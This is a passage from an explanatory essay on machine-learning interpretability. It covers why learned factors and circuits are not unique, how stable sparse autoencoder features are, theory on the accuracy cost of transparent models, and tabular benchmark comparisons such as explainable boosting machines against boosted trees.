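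Their theorem concerns any two or more independent factors z with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and j. In other words, a small change in any one factor changes all of the new variables. The proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile.
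2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable, so that the points form a round cloud.
3. Rotate or reflect the cloud using a matrix with no zero entries. The cloud keeps its shape, but each new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Reverse the conversions in steps 2 and 1.

Suppose an object is at the 50th percentile for colour and the 84th for size. On a standard normal scale, these values are 0 and 1. A 45-degree mixture turns them into 0.71 and −0.71, which are the 76th and 24th percentiles. If the size rises to the 98th percentile and the colour stays the same, both new variables change, to the 92nd and 8th percentiles.

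If one generator draws images from z, another can take f(z), undo f and draw exactly the same images. A program that receives only the images cannot tell which generator drew them, even though variables that are disentangled for one generator are entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes clear that even infinitely many images would not help.

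The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data, but a method could still succeed if real images have helpful structure and the method happens to favour the right solution. Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods of the time favoured the right solution. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few variables and rebuilds the image from them. They trained each kind on seven sets of simple images, with six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting, for a total of 12,600 models.

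The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. When they chose a setting using one data set and one score, then tried it on another data set with another score, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 55% of the time. These results come from small models from 2018, tested on mostly artificial images, so they are weak evidence of how newer methods would do. The theorem still applies to any method that uses only unlabelled data and makes no further assumptions.

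### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Extra information about each case can rule out the unwanted rotations. Suppose the records show whether each person studied engineering or literature, and verbal and numerical ability are uncorrelated within each group. Both abilities have variance 1 among engineers, but among literature students verbal ability has variance 4 and numerical ability has variance 1. General ability and the contrast are then uncorrelated among engineers, but their covariance among literature students is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Only the verbal and numerical factors are uncorrelated in both groups.

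Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) prove a result of this kind for neural networks in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*. One of their examples is a collection of chest X-rays with disease labels, where the hidden factors might include heart shape and lung shape. If the factors are independent within each label, and their distribution changes enough from one label to another, the method recovers them except for their order and scale. The basic proof also assumes unlimited data, images without noise and the correct number of hidden variables. A network that only learns to rebuild the images and predict the disease has no such guarantee. It can predict equally well from mixtures of the factors, so high accuracy doesn't show that it has found the right variables.

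Interventions can help too. If a vocabulary course raises scores on the two verbal tests and leaves the others alone, it changes one of the original factors but both of the rotated ones. An analyst who assumes that each intervention affects a single factor would choose the original pair. But a good night's sleep might raise all four scores equally, and the analyst would then choose general ability under the same assumption. The choice of factors therefore depends on which interventions the analyst has and whether each affects only one factor. Locatello and colleagues list interaction with the environment, grouped examples and data that unfold over time as promising sources of information.

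Another option is to assume sparsity, meaning that only a few hidden variables are active in any one case. If most people were average in one of the two abilities, their abilities would form a cross on a plot. Most people would then have one nonzero coordinate on the original axes but two on the rotated axes.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem about sparsity to data made by adding up a few directions out of many. Suppose two sets of directions both reproduce the data exactly, using at most k directions per example. The two sets must be the same apart from order and scale if different combinations of k directions within each set always give different results and the data contain enough combinations. For d directions, k·C(d,k)² suitably chosen examples are enough, where C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from d.

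With 16 directions and three active at a time, the theorem's guarantee requires 940,800 examples. With 16,384 directions and 64 active, a setting researchers use on language models, the number has more than 360 digits. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues recovered 16 artificial directions almost perfectly from 50,000 examples. But real language models don't meet the theorem's conditions, because there is too little data and the reconstruction is imperfect, so researchers have to measure consistency.

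A method based on a false assumption may still give the same answer every time. Someone who wrongly assumes that sleep affects a single ability would consistently find "general ability", but this consistency would not be evidence for the assumption.

### Many explanations of one trained network

Researchers studying a trained network know every weight and can run any experiment they like. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is enough to identify a single correct explanation, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

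One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A circuit is a part of a network that can carry out a behaviour on its own. The researchers tested every candidate part and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They could read each circuit as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

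A single unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one input is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if a researcher treats everything above 0.25 as "true", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might carry out its steps. A set of units counted as a match only if replacing their values with values from another input changed the output as the algorithm predicted. The researchers tried just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

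As the size of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

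These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In the example of the unit with three values, both readings are also correct, though incomplete, because one can tell from its value whether either input is on and whether both are. Another weakness of the circuit test is that it shows what a part can do alone, not whether the full network relies on it. The researchers suggest requiring a justification for leaving out the remaining parts. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. They acknowledge that results from tiny networks may not apply to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

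### Features that change from run to run

Language models are too big for such a search, but researchers can repeat an analysis and compare the results. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few features at a time from a large set. Each feature has a direction in activation space. Researchers usually count features from two runs as the same if their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

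Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Two runs on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

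Many of the unshared features were easy to describe, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature can therefore make sense to people and still be missing from another training run. Paulo and Belrose concluded that these features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Song and colleagues were more optimistic. By choosing settings that favoured consistency, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features on Pythia 160M. The 42% is the share of features that match, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The average similarity was 0.96 for the features that were active most often and 0.51 for the rarest, which matters if researchers are looking for signs of rare behaviour.

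Rotation is again part of the explanation. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were concentrated in a lower-dimensional region that was much the same in every run. The axes within that region seemed to differ between runs, much as psychologists' axes differ depending on whether they choose verbal or general ability.

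To test whether this could happen, the researchers made artificial data with 80 features in unrelated directions and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can make features unstable, although some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

Several changes make the features more stable, but they often have drawbacks. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an older type of sparse autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it captured only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the standard type. They avoided most of this loss by pooling the features from many runs, keeping the ones that recurred most often, and training briefly starting from those. This method requires training several autoencoders first.

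In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty for large weights. The share of working features that met a strict test of agreement across runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, only about 1,700 of 16,384 features survived in one of their models, and they suspect that starting with fewer features would give much of the same benefit.

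Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that stability depends heavily on how many features are active at a time. With 64 active, 64% of features were stable across three runs, compared with 56% with 128 active and only 3% with 256. Jedryszek and Crook used the same layer of the same small model, Pythia-70M, yet without the penalty, fewer than 10% of their features had a close match in another run. Such figures depend on how the autoencoder is trained as much as on the language model.

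Lim and colleagues could also predict which features were stable without repeating the training. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was whether a feature had close neighbours in the same autoencoder. Features with close neighbours were more likely to be stable, the opposite of what they had expected.

Repeating the analysis can reveal a failure that scoring feature descriptions does not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well, but few of the features recurred across runs.

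### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Whether two descriptions count as the same depends on which differences matter, and so far each group of researchers has set its own rule. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general definition of interpretability based on symmetries, which are changes that leave some important property intact. They suggest four conditions:

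- *Inference equivariance:* a person can translate an input into familiar terms and predict the output, and the prediction matches the model's own output after translation.
- *Information invariance:* a much smaller set of variables can replace the input without losing any information about the output.
- *Concept-closure invariance:* translation preserves what each term covers. Translating "black" as "noir" passes, but translating it as "un" fails.
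- *Structural invariance:* the model has a form that the person can reason about, such as a linear formula for someone who thinks in linear terms.

The condition on inference can be tested directly. A researcher could describe applicants to a loan officer in ordinary words, ask the officer to predict what the bank's network will decide, and compare the predictions with the network's decisions. Testing every input is rarely possible, since even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. The condition on information is meant to help, because a few variables have far fewer combinations to check.

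The other two conditions, on structure and concepts, separate problems that people often treat as one. The sprinkler network with random strings for names can meet the structure condition but not the concept condition. Barbiero and colleagues likewise reject a decision tree that takes raw pixels as input, because individual pixels aren't concepts people use. They also reject a model with named concepts if an arbitrary neural network turns those concepts into a prediction.

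One objection is that interpretability depends too much on the user and the task to have a universal definition. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their conditions explicitly refer to a person. This seems to be the proposal's main strength, because anyone who calls a model interpretable would have to specify the person, the translation and the kind of model the person can handle.

As it stands, though, the definition allows no errors in inference, so a loan officer who correctly predicts 99% of decisions fails that condition just like one who guesses. Researchers would need to choose an acceptable error rate before using the definition with real people. The definition also would not make descriptions unique. For example, a psychologist who understands both pairs of factors could accept either version of the four-test model.

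### Uniqueness and meaning

If the conditions in Taeb and colleagues' theorem hold, a certain variable must be one of the real factors behind the X-rays. A doctor still has to work out what the variable represents, such as the width of the heart. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the doctor will recognise it, and the researchers assume separately that the doctor will.

Conversely, a model can have several correct descriptions and still be easy to understand. The bank's loan tree checks late payments first, but it could start with the age of the accounts. If the accounts average at least two years old, it would grant the loan to anyone with fewer than three late payments. If they are younger, it would also require a debt ratio of 0.40 or less. This tree makes exactly the same decisions as the original, and the existence of one doesn't make the other opaque. Similarly, anyone who knows a person's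 verbal and numerical abilities can work out their general ability and contrast with a little arithmetic.

Two descriptions of a network differ in substance when they predict different results for some experiment. If one description relies on a unit that the other leaves out, researchers can switch off that unit in the full network and see whether the behaviour changes. They may find that the network has two circuits for the behaviour and needs only one at a time. Both descriptions would then be correct but incomplete, and someone who wanted to remove the behaviour would need to know about both circuits.

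## What theory says about the accuracy cost of transparency

A bank that insists on a short decision tree can end up with a more accurate model than a bank that will accept any kind of model. The first bank has fewer models to choose from, and the best short tree can't be more accurate than the best model of any kind. But neither bank gets the best model available to it. Each gets whatever model a program finds using a limited number of past loans.

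### The best model in a smaller class

Let M be all the models that a builder might use, T the transparent ones among them, and R(f) the share of new cases that model f gets wrong. Then

min R(f) over f in M ≤ min R(f) over f in T

because every model in T is also in M. The two sides may be equal or far apart.

A generalized additive model (GAM) can't always correctly predict a staircase light that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, which is the exclusive-or pattern. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can plot each input's effect. Here each curve is two numbers, a₀ and a₁ for the lower switch being down or up, and b₀ and b₁ for the upper one. The model predicts "on" if the total is above zero. To be right every time, it needs a₀ + b₁ and a₁ + b₀ to be positive, and a₀ + b₀ and a₁ + b₁ to be negative. But both pairs add up to a₀ + a₁ + b₀ + b₁, which can't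 be positive and negative at once, so the model must get at least one of the four positions wrong. If all four are equally common, its error rate is at least 25%, however much data it has.

A tree that checks one switch and then the other makes no errors and is just as easy to read. So the 25-point loss in accuracy comes from additivity rather than from transparency in general. A GAM with an extra term for the pair of switches would avoid it too.

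Short trees also fail on longer versions of the pattern. If a corridor has ten switches and the light is on when an odd number are up, a tree has to check all ten to do better than guessing, and the smallest perfect tree has 1,024 leaves. People can state the rule in one sentence, but neither short trees nor GAMs can express it.

Barbiero (2026) argues in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that a model can satisfy his conditions for interpretability and still represent any function, so the trade-off is an artefact of how people design models. If he is right, the two sides of the inequality are equal for models of that kind. However, large decision trees can already represent any function of yes-or-no inputs, and a tree may need 1,024 endings to represent a rule, so a model that can represent a rule may not be able to do so briefly.

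### Three sources of error

A trained model's error rate on new cases is the sum of three parts:

- approximation error, the error rate of the best model in the class
- estimation error, the extra error that comes from choosing a model using a limited sample
- optimisation error, the extra error that comes from a program failing to find the model that fits the sample best

The inequality covers only approximation error. A constraint often reduces estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the sample by chance.

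Suppose a bank records five yes-or-no facts about each borrower, which can occur in 32 combinations. Only one of the facts, whether the borrower has paid late before, affects repayment, and 20% of borrowers do the opposite of what it suggests. No model can have an error rate below 20%. One program fills in a table with a separate verdict for each of the 32 combinations, using the majority outcome among past loans. Another may use only a single check, and has to work out which fact to check. If every combination occurs equally often, their expected error rates on new loans are roughly:

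| Past loans | Table of 32 verdicts | Single check |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32% | 22% |
| 96 | 26% | 20% |
| 288 | 21% | 20% |

With one loan per combination, the table copies each outcome, including the misleading 20%. The single check averages over 16 loans on each side. Both model classes contain the ideal rule, so restricting the model to a single check leaves approximation error unchanged and removes most of the estimation error. The single check's advantage disappears with enough loans.

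The staircase light shows how optimisation error arises. CART, the program that built Breiman's single trees, chooses one check at a time. Suppose the records also include the weather and the day of the week. Whichever way one switch points, the light is on half the time, so a switch scores no better than the weather as a first check. A two-level tree that checks both switches would predict the light perfectly, but CART can easily miss it. Someone who then compared CART with a neural network might attribute CART's errors to transparency when the search caused them.

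### When enforcing transparency costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) formalized this reasoning in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They assumed only that someone can judge each model in the larger class to be interpretable or not, without defining interpretability themselves, and asked what happens when training is restricted to the models that pass.

The analysis covers yes-or-no predictions and assumes the training cases are independent draws from the same population as the new ones. Which models count as interpretable can depend on the task and the audience but not on the training data. The main results also assume that the program finds the model with the fewest training errors. The analysis leaves out cases where people disagree about what is interpretable, or where they care only about understanding individual predictions.

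Under these assumptions, enforcing interpretability costs accuracy when it raises approximation error by more than it lowers estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard result to limit the second quantity. With high probability, estimation error is at most a constant times

√((V + log(1/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of training cases, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The bank's table can give any verdicts to its 32 combinations, so V is 32. The single check allows only 12 different rules (five facts in two directions each, plus "always grant" and "always refuse"), and its V is 3.

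If m is far larger than V for the bigger class, estimation error is small with or without the constraint, and only approximation error matters. With less data, the constraint may not reduce accuracy and may even improve it. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that this explains why some researchers report losing accuracy to interpretability and others report gaining it.

A larger class can have the lower estimation error. When a class contains a nearly perfect model, the limit on its estimation error can shrink in proportion to V/m, which is faster than √(V/m). Suppose the larger class has a V of 32 and contains a nearly perfect model, while the smaller class has a V of 3 and doesn't. With 1,000 cases, and ignoring constants, the limits are 0.03 for the larger class and 0.05 for the smaller one. Restricting the choice to the smaller class could then increase both approximation error and estimation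 error.

These formulas rarely help someone choose a model. Nobody knows the approximation error of either model class before trying it, and the difference between two upper bounds may not be close to the difference between the actual errors. *An accuracy-interpretability tradeoff*, a set of seminar slides from the appliedAI Institute, calls the results "not very informative" for this reason. The formulas show that either outcome is possible, but a stronger argument is needed to show which is likely.

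### The argument from many good models

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the trade-off as a situation in which no accurate model is interpretable. Rudin and her colleagues argue that, for many problems, the set of accurate models is so large that it probably includes an interpretable one.

They call it the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman had used the name for the way many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as

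{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ}

where F is a class of models, L is the average loss on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If L is the error rate and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

One of their theorems gives the intuition. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, 1% of them are nearly as good as the best, and the simple models are a random sample of the class. Then 526 simple models are enough to include a good one with over 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, about 5,200 are enough.

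But simple models aren't a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. They hope that simple models are spread fairly evenly through the larger class. The corridor light example shows how this can fail, because every short tree is equally useless there. The theorem also concerns the models that would do well on the whole population, and nobody can observe which models those are.

Another theorem replaces random sampling with the assumptions that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it and that small changes to a model cause only small changes in its loss. If the set is large enough to hold several balls of models that don't overlap, each ball contains at least one simple model that is also accurate. Approximation theory supports the first assumption for some pairs of model classes. For example, step functions with enough steps can come close to any smooth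 curve.

However, the theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its assumption. If every good model has a simple neighbour with nearly the same loss, then so does the best model, and an accurate simple model exists whatever the size of the Rashomon set. A large set guarantees more of them. To apply the theorem, a builder would need to know that simple models come close to the good ones, which is nearly the same as knowing that an accurate simple model exists.

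The rest of the evidence is empirical. Semenova and colleagues estimated the Rashomon ratios of 38 public data sets by sampling decision trees with seven levels, using a margin of five percentage points. On every data set with a large ratio, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, had accuracies within about five points of one another. The algorithms also did equally well on some data sets with small ratios, which the researchers thought might partly reflect how they had measured the ratio.

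"Large" here meant about 10⁻³⁷%, and "small" meant 10⁻⁴⁰% or less. These ratios are tiny mostly because of how the researchers counted, so good models could still be common. A seven-level tree has 128 endings, and randomly chosen verdicts would match one particular set of 128 with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷%. So a "large" ratio is roughly what we would expect if most choices of checks worked well once each ending had the right verdict.

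These experiments suggest an easy test, which is to run several ordinary algorithms on a data set. If they do about equally well, it is probably worth looking for a transparent model that does so too. A correlation across 38 tables can't guarantee that the search will succeed, and losing five points of accuracy may be too much in some uses.

### How noise shrinks the gap

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* why so many models do about equally well on data about people. They point to noise in the labels, which are the outcomes a model learns to predict. Whether someone commits a crime after leaving prison may depend on whether they find a job, which the records can't show in advance. Clerks also record some outcomes incorrectly.

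Suppose that a random fraction r of the labels flip, and that a model disagrees with the original labels in a fraction e of cases. It disagrees with the new labels if it was right and the label flipped, or if it was wrong and the label didn't. Its measured error is therefore

(1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = r + (1 − 2r)e.

If r is 0.3, a model with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 32%, and one with a true error of 10% has a measured error of 34%. The gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to two.

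A test set of 1,000 cases is barely large enough to detect a gap of this size. If the builder tests the models on separate sets of 1,000, the gap has a standard error of 2.1 points, larger than the gap. Testing both on the same cases reduces the standard error to between 0.7 and 1.2 points, depending on how much the models' mistakes overlap. The gap is then 1.6 to 2.8 standard errors, compared with at least four if no labels had flipped.

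How much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks made the errors, the better model gets 50 more people right in every 1,000, but the noise makes the gap look like only two percentage points. If the outcomes themselves are partly a matter of chance, 32% and 34% are the real error rates, and the better model is only two points more accurate. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real data sets are noisy, and suspect a mixture of causes.

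By the same arithmetic, label noise enlarges the Rashomon set. When r is 0.3, a margin of five points on the noisy labels admits models up to 12.5 points less accurate than the best model on the original labels.

Semenova and colleagues also describe a less direct way that noise can lead to simple models. Noise makes a model's loss more variable, so training results become a worse guide to results on new data. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class. In that class, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one, and some of those may be simpler still.

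They prove that the variance of the loss rises with label noise; for the model with a true error of 5%, it goes from 0.05 to 0.22. They also prove that shallower trees have a larger Rashomon ratio, provided that every leaf of every good tree has a clear enough majority and that some of the inputs are too uninformative to make a good tree by themselves. Other parts of the argument rest on experiments. On four real data sets, the analyst's usual procedure selected shallower trees as they added noise. On 12 data sets, the number of good four-level trees rose on average as they flipped up to 25% of the labels. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on such experiments.

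A large ratio in a simple class is weak evidence on its own that simple models are accurate, because it compares the models only with the best in that class. For the staircase light, every tree with a single check is wrong half the time, so the ratio is 100% even though all the trees are useless. In the procedure that Semenova and colleagues describe, the analyst avoids this problem by switching to a simpler class only after it does better on held-out data. But the evidence that simple models are accurate then comes from the held-out data, and the ratio explains why there are several to choose from.

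Rudin accepts that the argument is limited to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so in image recognition r is close to zero and a five-point gap remains five points. She expects complex networks to do best on images and language, and simple models to match them on most noisy tabular data. An early example came from Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac. He reported in a 2001 reply to Breiman that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data. Breiman thought this was an exception, while Rudin thinks it is the norm. Only comparisons on many data sets can settle the disagreement.

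### A simple model may be hard to find

Even if an accurate and simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Suppose the right rule is to grant a loan if the borrower has no late payments and low debt, or has old accounts and a guarantor, or has a high income and no other loans. This rule consists of three groups of conditions joined by "or". Dziugaite and colleagues use rules of this form as an example where transparency makes learning much harder. No efficient program can reliably find an accurate rule in this form unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

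The program can learn the same rule efficiently in another form. Any borrower who satisfies at least one of the groups also satisfies every "or" statement made by taking one condition from each group, such as "no late payments, or a guarantor, or a high income". So the program can start with every statement of this kind and delete each one that some creditworthy borrower fails. With 30 yes-or-no facts, it starts with 216,000 statements. The finished rule is accurate, but it may contain thousands of statements, too many for anyone to read.

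The less readable rule may also need more data. In the bounds that Dziugaite and colleagues give, the number of examples it needs grows with n³ instead of 3n, where n is the number of facts. For 30 facts, that is 27,000 instead of 90, before multiplying by a factor for the accuracy required. The readable rule is no less accurate and can need fewer examples, but learning it takes far more computing.

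Similar results hold for decision trees. Koch, Strassle and Tan proved in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) that finding the smallest accurate tree is hard even if the program can obtain the correct label for any case it selects. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends this to programs that may return a tree several times larger than necessary. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) argues that it is hard to find even a small tree that is mildly correlated with the data. However, it acknowledges that all such results depend on worst-case data, and ordinary loan records may be much easier.

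In practice, programs can often find the best small model. CORELS, a program that Rudin's group helped to develop, does this for rule lists, which are sequences of if-then rules. It minimises the share of training cases a list gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. It rules out many lists at once to save time. If λ is 0.01 and the program has already found a list that scores 0.35 on this measure, it can ignore every list with 35 or more rules, because their penalties alone add up to at least 0.35. On records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS found a provably optimal list of three rules in under a minute. According to the appliedAI Institute slides, its practical limit is around 30 features.

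Rudin reports that newer programs find accurate, sparse decision trees within seconds or minutes, even on large data sets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that GOSDT, one of these programs, produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method but could take up to 100 times as long.

Some programs can list every good tree. *VAR* (2025) notes that researchers can now produce complete Rashomon sets for sparse trees and GAMs, but only partial samples for rule lists and neural networks. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) still describes a full listing as intractable in general, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) is an attempt to make it more efficient for trees.

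Proving that a tree is optimal helps explain a gap in accuracy. If CART does worse than a random forest, the cause could be the limits of small trees or a poor search. If the best possible tree with ten leaves also does worse, a poor search isn't the cause. But the proof applies only to the training data, the chosen size limit and the yes-or-no questions available to the program.

### Inputs that already have meanings

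None of these theorems depends on what the inputs mean. In Semenova and colleagues' theorem about random sampling, "simpler" means only that a model comes from a smaller set. The theorems therefore concern the accuracy lost by making a model small, which isn't always enough to make it transparent.

Rudin's claim is narrower than the theorems because it covers only structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. She says that there is often no significant trade-off for such data. Semenova and colleagues likewise warn that their seven-level trees may represent other models poorly on images.

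The choice of columns affects accuracy as well as meaning. If the corridor records include a column for whether an odd number of switches are up, a tree with a single check predicts the light perfectly. Without that column, no short tree does better than guessing. The approximation error of a transparent class therefore depends on work that people did before training. Rudin agrees that building transparent models can take a lot of expertise, but she thinks the effort is worthwhile in high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. A neural network may construct a useful quantity of this kind by itself, but people then have to find out what it represents.

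## Benchmark comparisons on tabular data

Bruce Hoadley found that all his credit models performed equally well. Breiman thought this was an exception, while Rudin thought it was the norm. Tabular data are the best place to test who was right, because the columns already have meanings, so a builder can make a model transparent without first working out what its inputs represent. Researchers have now compared transparent and opaque models on hundreds of tables. For years the best transparent models performed nearly as well as the best opaque ones, but a new kind of opaque model has recently outperformed both.

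### What a fair comparison requires

Every training program has settings that its user chooses in advance, such as how many trees to build. Tuning means trying many combinations of settings and keeping the one that produces the most accurate model. A fair comparison gives each program the same training rows and a similar tuning budget, then tests the finished models on rows not used in training or tuning.

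Researchers usually do this with nested cross-validation. They divide the rows into, say, five parts and set one aside. They split the other four again to choose the settings, then train a model with those settings and test it on the part set aside. Repeating this for each part tests every row once. Without the inner split, researchers would choose settings by looking at the test rows, and programs with more settings to try would have more chances to score well by luck.

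Accuracy can be a misleading measure when one class is rare. One of the ten data sets in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) has 284,807 transactions, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. A model that never predicts fraud is 99.83% accurate on this data set but detects no fraud. Many comparisons therefore report the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. A difference of 0.01 in AUC is one point.

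### How an explainable boosting machine works

The transparent model in most of these comparisons is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced as part of a software package. An EBM is a GAM, usually with some extra terms for pairs of inputs:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a constant, each f with one input is a curve, and each f with two inputs is a surface.

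Suppose that an EBM has to predict how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour. The program fits it roughly like this:

1. Start by predicting the average, say 190 bicycles, for every row.
2. Fit a very small decision tree to the errors, using only the hour of the day. The tree might find that rentals are 170 below the prediction before 7 a.m. and 70 above it afterwards. Add a small fraction of this, say 1%, to the curve for the hour, so the curve falls by 1.7 before 7 a.m. and rises by 0.7 afterwards.
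3. Do the same for temperature, using the errors that remain, then for humidity and every other column.
4. Repeat the cycle, often thousands of times, until predictions on held-back rows stop improving.
5. Find the pairs of columns that would reduce the remaining errors most, and fit a surface for each of them in the same way.

Each tree in the second step uses only the hour, so the program can add them all into one curve. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the leading programs for boosted trees, also add small corrections one at a time. But each of their trees can use any of the columns, so nobody can reduce thousands of them to a few plots. Comparing an EBM with boosted trees therefore comes close to isolating how much accuracy a builder loses by keeping the model additive.

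A person reads the model by looking up the height of each curve and adding the heights. If the curve for hour of day is at +200 for 8 a.m., that hour adds 200 bicycles to the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the heights are on a logarithmic scale, where +0.7 roughly doubles the odds.

The bicycle example also shows why the pairs matter. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses real rental records in which rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days and around midday, more broadly, on days off. A GAM with a single curve for the hour averages these patterns and is wrong on both kinds of day. Adding a surface for the hour and the type of day corrects this error. If the surface is −150 at 8 a.m. on a day off, the hour adds only 50 bicycles on a Sunday morning.

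### From single rules to the FICO contest

In 1993 the computer scientist Robert Holte tested the accuracy of rules that use only one column. On most of his 16 data sets, the best such rule was only a few percentage points less accurate than a decision tree from C4, a leading program of the time. This was partly due to the data sets, which researchers used for almost every comparison and which turned out to be easy.

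The statistician David Hand later found that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). He measured predictive power as the improvement over always predicting the most common outcome. Suppose always predicting "repaid" is wrong for 40% of loans, the best complex model for 10% and a simple model for 13%. The simple model achieves 27 of the 30 percentage points of improvement, or 90%, but it also makes 30% more mistakes than the complex one, so the difference can seem small or large depending on how it is described.

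In 2018 FICO released records of about 10,000 loan applicants for a contest in explaining opaque models. Rudin's team entered a transparent model instead, which used a final formula to combine ten small scales, each based on related columns. Rudin reports in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that it had an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806. Among the opaque models, the best accuracy was 73%, from boosted trees, and the best AUC was 0.80, from a neural network.

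These results are best read as a tie, because each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points even if all 10,000 applicants had served as test cases. The prizes did not depend on accuracy alone. Rudin's team won a Recognition Prize, while the First Prize went to an IBM model with an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUC of 0.62. A tie still supports Rudin's argument, since it means a lender using these records would gain no accuracy from the opaque model.

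### Additive models against boosted trees

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other widely used models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned all the models extensively and used cross-validation, for a total of 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each data set. They also judged how easy the GAMs' plots were to read. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. An earlier study by the same group, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, had reached the same conclusion with five GAMs and six other models.

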